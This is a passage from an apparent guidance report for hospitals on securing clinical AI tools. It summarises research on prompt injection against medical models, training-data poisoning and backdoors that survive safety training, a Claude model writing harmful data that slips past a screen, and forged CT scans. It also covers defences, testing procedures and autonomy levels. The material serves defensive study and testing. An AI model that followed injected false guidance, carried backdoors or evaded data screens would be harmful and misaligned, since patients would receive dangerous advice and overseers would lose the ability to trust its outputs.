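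### How often the attacks work

The South Korean study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), compared 108 simulated patient conversations containing injected text with 108 without it. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, and ran each one three times per condition on three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each conversation had six turns. They injected the text at the third turn and counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth. Some of the text used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid. The rest cited invented studies or guidelines to promote more dangerous choices, including thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

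The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4%. Without injected text, the models made the unsafe recommendation in four of 108. The patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, but the models still made the unsafe recommendation at the sixth in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku resisted six attacks, including all three that promoted thalidomide, and the other two models resisted none.

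Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, using code that altered the patient's first message in the browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five runs per model are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show that using a larger model was not a sufficient defence in October 2025.

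The overall success rate of 94.4% is safer to use than the breakdown by harm. The article reports 33 successes in 36 conversations with extremely high potential harm, but its table lists five scenarios in that category, which would make 45 conversations with three models and three runs each. The test also favors the attacker, since the injected text is inside the patient's own message and no clinician reads the answer. The 94.4% does not account for the chance that an attacker fails to get the text into the message.

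The inserted text can also be in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 attacks on four models that process both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides, and added an instruction to report that the organ was healthy. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in the preceding image. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the instruction and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the fewest, but its rate still rose from 17% to 57%. The attack success rate, meaning the share of answers that the instruction flipped, was 67% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

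Clusmann and colleagues also tried having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and review the first answer. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. A prompt that demanded ethical behaviour reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but failed with the other three. These models all date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but hospitals still receive scans from outside radiologists on discs and through shared servers, which the researchers named as a likely route for attacks.

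*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure how much harm an attack does, since successful attacks can differ widely in severity. Most of its 9,697 cases are harmless or borderline questions included for comparison. Another 644 contain a direct attack, and 582 contain an indirect attack in a retrieved document. A separate AI model scores each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that score 2 or more, and the clinical harm rate is the share that score 3 or more. Because both rates are based on harm scores, neither measures whether the model complied with the injected text.

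The two rates differ most for indirect attacks. With Qwen-2.5-72B, direct attacks led to a score of at least 2 in 77.6% of cases and at least 3 in 65.7%. For indirect attacks, the figures were 53.1% and 7.8%. All 13 models tested produced severe harm less often when the hostile text was in a document than in the user's question. That is mildly good news for the discharge assistant, which reads documents. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the scoring model failed to return a usable score for over a quarter of the attacked cases and the researchers counted those as unsafe.

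*MPIB* also gives a reason to test defences instead of assuming they work. One defence, which told models to prioritise the system's instructions over retrieved documents, raised the success rate of indirect attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 57.8% to 75.0%.

More recent models remain vulnerable to false statements. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 model set-ups, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February or March 2026. They inserted into each of 10,932 medical questions one plausible false sentence that supported a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, here the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%.

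A false claim overturned 69.5% of correct answers when it seemed to come from a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure, and 18.5% when it seemed to come from the patient. For the discharge assistant, a forged clinic letter is therefore probably more dangerous than a misleading message from a patient.

Accuracy on medical questions did not reliably predict resistance to the false sentence. With longer reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 81.3%, but the false sentence overturned 65.0% of Gemini's correct answers and 36.1% of GPT-5.4's. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly more resistant and Gemini slightly less.

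The attack success rate fell to 18.7% when the models also saw a true sentence supporting the right answer, along with a false one for every wrong answer. A real record usually contains evidence on both sides, so it may offer some of the same protection. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web cut the attack success rate on one set of very hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. A warning that the added context might be false lowered success rates by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

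Zhou and colleagues had a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers review 89 of the answers. In 34, the model adopted the false claim and gave a wrong answer that could have caused serious harm. The panel also checked a sample of the questions and judged that the correct answer was still correct after the sentence was added in 84.3% of them. Some of the failures may therefore have been reasonable answers, because the added sentence had changed the question.

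### Why several agents are not much safer than one

Some developers have built medical systems in which several AI agents discuss a case to catch each other's mistakes, as doctors do. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether this protects against injected text. They compared a single model with two such systems. MDAgents gives simple cases to one AI clinician and complex ones to a team, while in MedAgents a group of AI specialists discusses each case until they agree. The researchers ran the systems on two freely available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

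The cases were 591 questions from US medical licensing examinations. At the end of the record, each attack added a passage in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight kinds of passage contained commands, and the other six used persuasion. The attack success rate is the share of cases, among those the AI answered correctly without the passage, in which it switched to the attacker's chosen answer when the passage was added.

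The table shows the results without a defence, with PromptArmor, and with a new defence the researchers developed. PromptArmor, which looks for injected text and removes it, was the strongest of the seven existing defences they tried.

| System | No defence | PromptArmor | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
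| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

With Qwen, MDAgents did barely better than the single model, and with Llama it did worse. MedAgents helped somewhat, but the attacker still succeeded in more than a fifth of cases. Discussion helps when agents make different mistakes, because the majority can outvote the one that is wrong. Here every agent read the same record containing the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack, and in almost two thirds with one. A hospital whose supplier describes a second AI as a safety check should ask whether that AI reads the same text as the first.

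Existing defences had trouble stopping persuasive text. For MDAgents, the best of them stopped both kinds of command, but a note that attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against whichever defence worked best on it. PromptArmor, which searches for instructions, flagged none of the injected texts that the researchers took from *MPIB* and *MedMisBench*.

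### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues took the records in which a system had followed false injected text and separately asked the same model to judge that text against the patient's findings. It rejected the text in 84% to 89% of those records. The model had enough medical knowledge to identify the problem but did not apply it when making the decision.

Their defence adds this separate check in four steps after the system gives its first answer. In one example, a newborn's mother has HIV. The right treatment is zidovudine, an antiviral drug, but an injected note says that experts recommend only reassurance, and MDAgents gives the same recommendation.

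First, a small model labels every sentence in the record as either an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. The injected note counts as a judgment. Second, a larger model checks whether any judgment in the record supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the process ends and the answer stands. The injected note supports reassurance, so the process continues. Third, the larger model compares each judgment with the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer. The injected note fails this check, while a true statement that the baby is at high risk passes. Fourth, the software deletes whatever failed and MDAgents decides again, this time recommending zidovudine.

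The first step prevents the injected text from being used as evidence for itself. When the researchers left out this step, the expert-consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% under the full defence. When there was no attack, the defence changed only 0.2% of correct answers.

The defence can, however, delete true information that the model does not know. When the researchers added notes supporting the right answer, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but with the defence on it was 93%. On the hardest set of questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced this to 52%. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, because a specialist's letter is most valuable when it contains something the reader did not know.

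Attackers can also adapt to the defence. When an attacker could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times, 27% to 35% of attacks got through with the defence, compared with 54% to 84% without it. Most attackers would probably succeed less often in a hospital, because an outsider who sends a letter will rarely see what the assistant did with it. A patient who receives the finished instructions could learn something from them, and an insider could learn much more.

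The low percentages in the table may also overstate how well the defence works, because they come from multiple-choice questions, whereas the discharge assistant writes free text. When the researchers used *MPIB*'s indirect attacks, which call for written recommendations, the defence reduced the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%, a much smaller improvement than in the table.

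Examination questions are also shorter and tidier than patient records, which spread over many notes. Every attack in the study began with the text already in the record, so the results do not show how easily someone could put it there. The defence cannot catch a false laboratory value because it treats observations as correct, so the hospital has to check those at the laboratory or the device. The researchers did not test commercial models. The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 examination-length records. A hospital that discharges 300 patients a week would pay around 60 cents a week at that length, and more for real records.

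### A test the hospital can commission

Published success rates for these attacks range from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the model, the inserted text and the definition of success. The hospital therefore needs to test its own assistant, using the same version and settings as its staff. An independent security firm can run the attacks, but the hospital's clinicians have to supply the right answers and judge the harm. A suitable procedure has seven steps.

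1. **Agree on the rules.** The hospital gets the supplier's written permission and a test copy of the assistant, filled with invented patients or records without identifying details. Nobody tests on live records, because staff might copy a false passage into a real patient's notes. The test copy must also have no connection to the real clinic calendar.

2. **Decide what counts as failure.** For the discharge assistant, this could be a changed medication, a missing warning, a wrong appointment or the release of another patient's data. The clinical manager sets the acceptable limit for each before seeing any results.

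3. **Run the records clean.** The tester first gives the assistant untouched records and keeps those it handles correctly. Otherwise, ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. It is worth running each record several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same input.

4. **Insert the text through every real entry point.** A passage pasted into the notes does not test the scanner, the portal or the image viewer. The tester should send a letter through the hospital's usual scanning process, and do the same for each other source in the inventory. Some passages should give commands. Others should imitate guidelines, specialist opinions and exceptions to dosing rules, since authoritative text did the most damage in *MedMisBench*.

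5. **Add true and harmless passages.** These show whether a defence is throwing away useful information. If the assistant ignores a forged letter and also ignores a real cardiologist's letter, the hospital has exchanged one danger for another.

6. **Record decisions, actions and harm.** The tester notes what the assistant wrote, what it prepared for signature and what it did on its own, such as booking an appointment. Two clinicians then rate the possible harm without knowing which records contained an attack.

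7. **Let the tester adapt.** After the fixed set of passages, the tester gets a limited number of attempts to rewrite the ones that failed. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, most published success rates still come from fixed sets, and tests with adaptive attackers have repeatedly overturned them.

If the tester tampers with 20 records that the assistant would otherwise handle correctly, about five decisions should change (26.8% of 20), assuming the assistant is as vulnerable as MDAgents with Qwen and no defence. With the four-step defence, the expected number is 0.7 (3.7% of 20).

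Testing 20 tampered records is enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to show that the assistant is safe. If tampering changes the assistant's decisions 3.7% of the time, a test of 20 records will find no changed decisions almost half the time. The hospital would need about 80 tampered records with no changed decisions to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.7%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of text tested. A hospital with a small budget should use the largest share of its test records on the entry points that outsiders can reach most easily.

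If the assistant fails the test, the results by entry point show where to act first. If only scanned letters cause trouble, the hospital can stop the assistant from reading them until the supplier has a fix, and have a nurse or doctor review them instead. Patients would lose some convenience, but the other 90% of the assistant's work might continue. Once the fix is in place, the tester should repeat the attacks that the assistant failed to withstand, as well as the true and harmless passages, because the fix may have side effects.

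A small hospital that cannot pay for its own test can ask the supplier for one. It should ask which version the tester used, which entry points were included, what counted as success and whether the tester could adapt the attacks. A supplier that reports "99% of attacks blocked" may have tested only inserted commands. Neighbouring hospitals with the same assistant could also share the cost of a test, although each would have to check its own scanning process and settings.

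The results are valid only for the version tested. The discharge assistant's underlying model changed in November, so a test from October would be out of date. The recommended contract terms give the hospital 30 days' notice and a test copy, so it can repeat the test before a routine update. A security patch may arrive with only 72 hours' notice, which is long enough to run a short set of the most dangerous cases. The hospital should also retest when the assistant gains a new source of text or permission for a new action, even if the model stays the same.

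Each round of testing should include some old passages, so that the hospital can compare versions of the assistant, and some new ones. The hospital should withhold part of the set from the supplier, which might otherwise adjust the assistant to pass those exact cases. It should also store the whole set as carefully as it stores passwords, because an attacker could use the passages that worked to harm patients.

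## Checking models, training data and medical images for tampering

Adding false passages to test records shows how the discharge assistant handles bad text, but not whether someone tampered with its language model before the hospital installed it or altered a scan before an imaging model read it. Detecting such tampering requires separate checks, and for several of them the hospital has to rely on evidence from its supplier.

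### How someone can corrupt a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from a huge collection, much of which comes from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes it for a task on a smaller set of examples, such as good discharge letters. Data poisoning means adding false or malicious material to the data at either stage. An attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers by poisoning web pages that the developer collects.

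Someone who has the model's files can change the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical information this way. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters to hospitals. Privacy rules often push health care towards models that run on local computers, and many developers build these from free models on public sites such as Hugging Face. An attacker can upload an edited copy that scores as well as the original on standard tests.

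Either method can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. For example, a discharge assistant might write correct doses for everyone except patients whose records mention a certain clinic. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also cite work by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the three main kinds of safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a compromised model on its own clean letters therefore cannot assume it has removed the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same persistence in small AI agents, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

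### How little false text it takes

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured the effect of very small amounts of medical misinformation in training data. They sorted the parts of The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, by how easily an outsider could add material. They classed raw web pages and video subtitles as vulnerable, and research abstracts from the US National Library of Medicine as stable because experts review the papers first. Most of the medical terms in The Pile were in research papers and abstracts, but web pages contained a significant share.

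The team then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write fake medical articles. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, it produced 150,000 of them within 24 hours. They trained their own models from scratch, some on clean text and some on text that included the fakes. In several models, the fakes made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. In the test with the smallest share, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%. Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 articles, so 2,000 would have cost a few dollars.

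To measure harm, the researchers gave the models ordinary phrases to complete, such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, and reviewed hundreds of the passages they wrote. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%.

A share of 0.001% is one token in 100,000. In a collection of one billion tokens, that is 10,000 tokens, or about 17 fake articles of the average length in the study. If all documents were about equally long, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding even one fake.

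The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, including MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing examinations. The English version of MedQA has 1,273 test questions covering all of medicine, so a model that got ten more vaccine questions wrong would lose only 0.8 percentage points. The questions are also multiple choice, and a model that picks the right option from a list can still write something harmful when it answers without options.

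The study is a limited guide to hospital products. The researchers trained their own models, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion weights, which are small by current standards. NYU Langone, the health system where they work, wrote incorrectly that they had injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. The study's models only continued a piece of text, whereas a commercial model goes through further training before a hospital uses it. The study does establish that a model that has learned false medical information can pass the usual medical tests.

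Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of trying to find every fake article in its training data. Their screen has three steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into simple claims, each of which links two medical concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats.
2. Software looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of known medical relationships. The one they used had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.
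3. If the software finds no match for a claim, it flags the passage as potentially harmful.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which accounts for both missed harmful passages and false alarms. These figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. Performance also depends heavily on the database. With another well-known medical database, the method recognised only about 11% of true and harmless relationships. For the discharge assistant, such a screen could catch a drug recommended for a disease it does not treat. It would miss a correct drug at the wrong dose for this patient, because the database contains general medical facts and does not include her kidney function.

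### What poisoned fine-tuning does to advice

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can change a model's advice much more drastically. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on patient notes from MIMIC-III, a database of real hospital records, paired with either normal or harmful answers. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or called for unnecessary scans. The table shows how often four of the models then made each recommendation.

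| Model | Answers used in fine-tuning | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Normal | 99.5% | 0.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Harmful | 20.4% | 60.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | Normal | 99.5% | 1.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | Harmful | 2.5% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Normal | 100.0% | 5.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Harmful | 12.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Normal | 88.6% | 1.5% | 62.7% |
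| PMC-Llama 13B | Harmful | 2.5% | 74.1% | 86.6% |

PMC-Llama's specialist medical training did not protect it. The newer Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models.

This attack needs many harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The harm increased with the share of harmful examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when they made up about three quarters of the total. Few outsiders could replace that much of a supplier's data. An insider or a contractor who does the fine-tuning would be a more likely culprit, so a hospital has reason to ask its supplier who has access to the data.

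Standard tests again did little to reveal tampering. On MedQA, the GPT-4o model that learned to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The biggest gap was on PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, where the same model scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%. But 61.2% would not look suspicious to a hospital without the clean counterpart for comparison, because another clean model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to recommend medical tests, scored 61.6%.

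Testing a model on the hospital's own past records would be better. Yang's poisoned models gave bad advice about ordinary patients without any trigger, so a few hundred discharge records would probably have exposed them. But the test would catch only the kinds of bad advice it covers. If it covered only doses and appointments, it would miss a model poisoned to advise against vaccination.

Yang and colleagues also found a possible warning sign in the model's weights. In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest weights added by fine-tuning grew as the share of harmful examples rose. The attack had changed 100% of the original model's recommendations for X-rays, and shrinking the large weights cut that to 72%. Shrinking them had less effect on the tasks where the attack was strongest. A supplier that holds the weights could use this sign to decide which models to examine more closely, but a hospital that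 rents a model over the internet cannot, because it never sees the weights.

### Why screening the training data is not enough

A supplier may say that it has screened its training data for harmful material. Screening removes crude attacks and much of the rubbish that gets in by accident, but recent experiments suggest that it doesn't prove the data is safe.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model behave harmfully. The data had to pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the harmful behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the screen, which a real attacker might be unable to do. Anthropic also uses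 other defences.

Removing the bad examples might not be the only difficulty, because an example's effect can depend on the data around it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that all contained a trigger, usually a first name. In several experiments, these examples had little or no effect by themselves, but the model learned a backdoor when the researchers added clean examples of the same kind without the trigger. In a harmless demonstration, the hidden behaviour was answering in German. The model never did this when trained on only the poisoned examples, but after clean examples were added, it answered in German for 72% of prompts containing the name and for none of the others.

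Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model link the odd behaviour to the trigger. If every example contains the trigger, the model could associate the behaviour with the task in general. Examples of the same task without the trigger or the odd behaviour provide the contrast needed to link the two. A batch of data that seems harmless alone could still contribute to a backdoor, so a supplier should test the finished model, trained on the full mixture, as well as each batch.

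Neither experiment involved a medical model. Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets that they had built for the purpose, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues never deployed theirs. The results therefore don't show how many hospital models have such flaws, or whether anyone has tried to plant them. Screening can also work poorly when there is no attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini and found that filtering the fine-tuning data often did surprisingly little to remove them.

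### Checks before the first patient

To address these concerns, Goh and colleagues propose a sequence of checks that a language model should pass before clinical use. The proposal is conceptual and untested, but it makes clear who should do what. The table adapts it to a hospital that buys its model from a supplier, and adds what to accept when the hospital cannot check something itself.

| Check | Who does it | What the hospital cannot verify | Evidence to accept instead |
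|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Supplier documents it; hospital IT security reviews it | Whether the documents cover all the data | Dated list of sources and filters, with an outside auditor's report |
| Model origin | Supplier documents it; IT security reviews it | What happened before the first documented version | Original developer and release, file fingerprints, list of later changes |
| Backdoor tests | Supplier or independent tester runs them; IT security reviews them | That no trigger exists | Report naming the version, the methods and the triggers tried |
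| Clinical reasoning | Clinical governance committee oversees it | How the model really reached its answers | The hospital's own results on local cases |
| Bounded first use | Clinical manager and IT security | How the model handles very rare cases | Logs and checked outputs from the first weeks |

**Data origin.** Goh and colleagues compare checking the origin of data to the duty of drug manufacturers to disclose where their ingredients come from. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on patient notes should record which systems the notes came from and which dates they cover. It may know little about the pretraining data, because the company that developed the underlying model may not have told it. The contract can require the supplier to disclose what it knows. Where the supplier does not know, the hospital should write "unknown" in its inventory and put more weight on the other checks.

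A hospital that trains a model on its own data also has to do the supplier's job of guarding against tampering. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million. The model then misses early lung cancers more often in certain groups of patients, and because the errors resemble familiar inequalities in care, nobody finds the cause for years. The article also cites studies in which researchers planted backdoors in health care AI with 100 to 500 samples, whatever the size of the dataset. The hospital can limit who may add training data, log every addition and keep a dated copy of each dataset, so that investigators can later work out what changed.

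**Model origin.** The most useful evidence of a model's origin is a file fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the code. IT security can compare the fingerprint of the supplier's starting model with the one the original developer published. If they match, nobody altered the file in between, though the original may itself be corrupt. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the supplier has to show the match for its starting model and then account for each later change. A hospital that rents a model has no file to check and can only ask the supplier for a signed statement of the exact version.

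**Backdoor tests.** A tester can try likely triggers, such as unusual characters or the names of clinics and drugs, and look for sudden changes in the model's answers, but cannot try every phrase. If the trigger is a clinic's name that appears in one discharge record in 10,000, a test with 80 records has less than a 1% chance of including it, while a hospital with 300 discharges a week would meet it about once every eight months. A clean report therefore means only that the tester found no backdoor with the triggers it tried. No test can prove a supplier's claim that its model is "backdoor-free".

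**Clinical reasoning.** Goh and colleagues want hospitals to go beyond examination questions and test the model on realistic cases that take several steps to solve. MedHELM, a collection from Stanford University, has 37 sets of tests covering 22 kinds of medical task. They also recommend local cases, such as triage examples that reflect the patients of the department where the model will work. They argue that a poisoned model may answer a single question correctly, but its flawed logic is more likely to show when it has to plan a patient's care. This is plausible for a model like Yang's, which gave bad advice all the time. It is much less convincing for a model with a backdoor, which can reason well until the trigger appears.

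*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also warns against using benchmark scores as the main sign of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and comparing their answers with medical knowledge bases. The clinical governance committee could first test the discharge assistant on subjects where bad advice would do the most harm, such as blood thinners, insulin and vaccination after a spleen operation.

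If a model fails at this point, Goh and colleagues advise the hospital to escalate the matter rather than just reject the model, because a failure after passing all the earlier checks may indicate a sophisticated attack. Weak models will probably cause most of these failures, but keeping the files and telling the supplier takes little effort, and other hospitals may be about to install the same version.

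A model's first clinical use should have a narrow purpose, so that staff can see whether it behaves as expected. Before the health system widens that use, Goh and colleagues want it to assess which data the model can reach, what actions it may take, how it could fail and how a failure would affect patients. The discharge assistant might start on one ward with 20 discharges a week, where it would draft instructions but not book anything. After four weeks, the clinical manager would have 80 drafts to compare with the final versions the doctors signed.

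A small hospital is unlikely to have the staff for all five checks. The *Embracing* article notes that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that read documents or act as agents. The hospital could therefore reasonably spend its testing budget on inserted text and local cases, and rely on the supplier's documents for where the data and model came from. The supplier has to provide those documents again whenever it changes the underlying model.

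### Scans that mislead a model or a radiologist

An attacker can also alter a patient's scan instead of the imaging model. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues warned that medicine was especially vulnerable to changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker calculates which pixels to adjust, and by how much, to push the model towards a different answer. The paper also pointed out that a clinic has a financial reason to alter its own images if an insurer uses AI to decide which treatments to pay for.

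Developers can make a model more resistant by training it on altered images, but Goh and colleagues note that nobody can anticipate every attack. Having a radiologist read the scan before seeing the model's answer is also a good defence, because the alteration does not affect what she sees.

That defence fails when the attacker adds or removes a visible finding. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used AI to insert lung tumours into CT scans and to erase real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in nearly all the patients with inserted tumours and judged nearly all those with erased tumours to be healthy. When told that some scans were fake, they still misjudged most of the altered ones. An AI screening tool did no better. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also connected a small device to its imaging network and intercepted scans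 on their way from the scanner.

Mirsky's team had to build a specialised system for one disease. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so a hospital should assume that convincing forgeries are now easier to make and possible for more kinds of scan, and should not rely on even a careful radiologist to spot them.

Some attackers may not need to enter the building. In 2023 the security firm Aplite reported that more than 3,800 medical imaging servers in over 110 countries were exposing the data of about 16 million patients on the internet. People who can read an archive cannot always change it, but an archive that accepts requests from unknown users already lacks its first layer of protection.

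### Signing and encrypting images

Scanners, archives and viewing screens exchange images in a standard format called DICOM, which supports two protections.

A digital signature shows whether an image has changed since the scanner made it. The scanner calculates a fingerprint of the image, as is done for a model's file, and signs it with a secret key. The archive or the radiologist's workstation checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has inserted a tumour along the way, the check fails. Encrypted transfer scrambles the image while it travels, so that a device on the network cannot read it or alter it unnoticed. It does not protect an image already in the archive, so a hospital needs signatures as well.

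Many hospitals use neither consistently, mostly for practical reasons. Scanners stay in service for a decade or more, and older ones may not support modern encryption. If one old viewing station doesn't support it, staff may leave encryption off for everything that connects to that station. Each device also needs its own keys, which staff have to issue, renew and cancel. Ordinary work can break a signature, for instance when a clerk corrects a misspelt name in the file or the archive compresses the image. Hospitals also assumed for years that anything inside their own network was safe, which Mirsky disproved with his small device.

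Signatures have limits too. An attacker who controls the scanner can make it sign a false image. A scan that a patient brings on a disc may have no signature at all, and a valid signature does not prove that the scan belongs to the right patient.

The cheapest improvement is to block access to the image archive from the public internet. IT security can then encrypt traffic between the scanners and the archive where the equipment allows it, and separate older machines from the rest of the network. Signatures may have to wait until the hospital buys new scanners and can make signing a condition of purchase. Until then, staff who doubt a scan can compare the archived copy with the one on the scanner, if the scanner still has it. Before surgery or another irreversible treatment, they can also repeat the scan. A second CT scan means more radiation and some delay, so repeating it makes sense mainly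 when the finding conflicts with earlier images, a biopsy or the patient's symptoms.

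## Deciding what the AI may do and limiting its access

Some tampering will get past any test, so the hospital also has to limit the damage a misled assistant can do. It has to decide which actions the assistant may take without a person's approval, then set technical limits that hold even when the model is wrong.

### Five levels of autonomy

An AI system's autonomy level is how far it may act on a given task without a person authorising that particular case. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations. For the discharge assistant, they could look like this:

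- **A0, informational support.** The assistant shows the doctor the patient's last five kidney results.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends a lower dose, and the doctor enters the change herself if she agrees.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares the lower dose as an order that is ready to go, and the doctor authorises it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It books a clinic visit within set limits, and nobody authorises that particular booking.
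- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It manages the patient's follow-up for months and adapts what it does along the way.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, rather than to a product, so a hospital learns very little when a supplier advertises an "A2 assistant". The discharge assistant does several things, and a single level would be too loose for medication changes or too strict for bookings. The same software can also have different levels in two hospitals if one makes a clerk confirm each booking and the other lets bookings go straight into the calendar.

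The level depends on whether the system can carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu describe other features separately, including how strongly the system influences a decision and whether it can adapt its own scope. A manager should still record these features, because they can make one A2 action much riskier than another.

At A2, the system moves from giving advice to preparing actions that a computer can execute. A doctor who accepts A1 advice still has to open the medication list, choose the drug and type the dose, which gives her several chances to notice a problem. At A2 she can release the change with one click. Liu and Liu require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so approving twelve discharges at once would not qualify.

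At A3, unlike A2, the doctor at the bedside no longer authorises the action, so the patient depends on rules that a manager set weeks earlier. A process that sends out a prescription unless a doctor objects within an hour also belongs at A3, because the doctor may never have looked at the prescription. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), such a process would not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law on clinical AI, and neither would checking a sample of the outputs or checking an output after it has reached the patient.

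Other schemes also treat the move to delegated action as the important step, but they number it differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and puts the critical transition at Level 3. Utah's draft has only three classes. A contract should therefore describe each action in words and give its level.

Liu and Liu applied their proposed scheme to documented systems and hypothetical cases to show how the classification works. This does not establish that any delegated action is safe. They call for independent evaluation of whether different people assign the same levels, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. A hospital can start on the first question by having the clinical manager and IT security classify the assistant's actions separately and then compare their answers.

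### Recording the limits and the evidence

A nurse's or pharmacist's scope of practice sets out what their licence allows them to do. Liu and Liu adapt this idea to software with a record of what the system may do and under which conditions. The record might allow the assistant to make bookings only for adults, at named clinics and within a date range set by a doctor.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a similar table for AI agents that do security work. It includes who is responsible for each permission and when the permission expires, two fields that would also suit a hospital. The expiry date is especially useful because permissions end by default. If nobody renews the assistant's booking permission at its review on 1 March, the assistant loses it.

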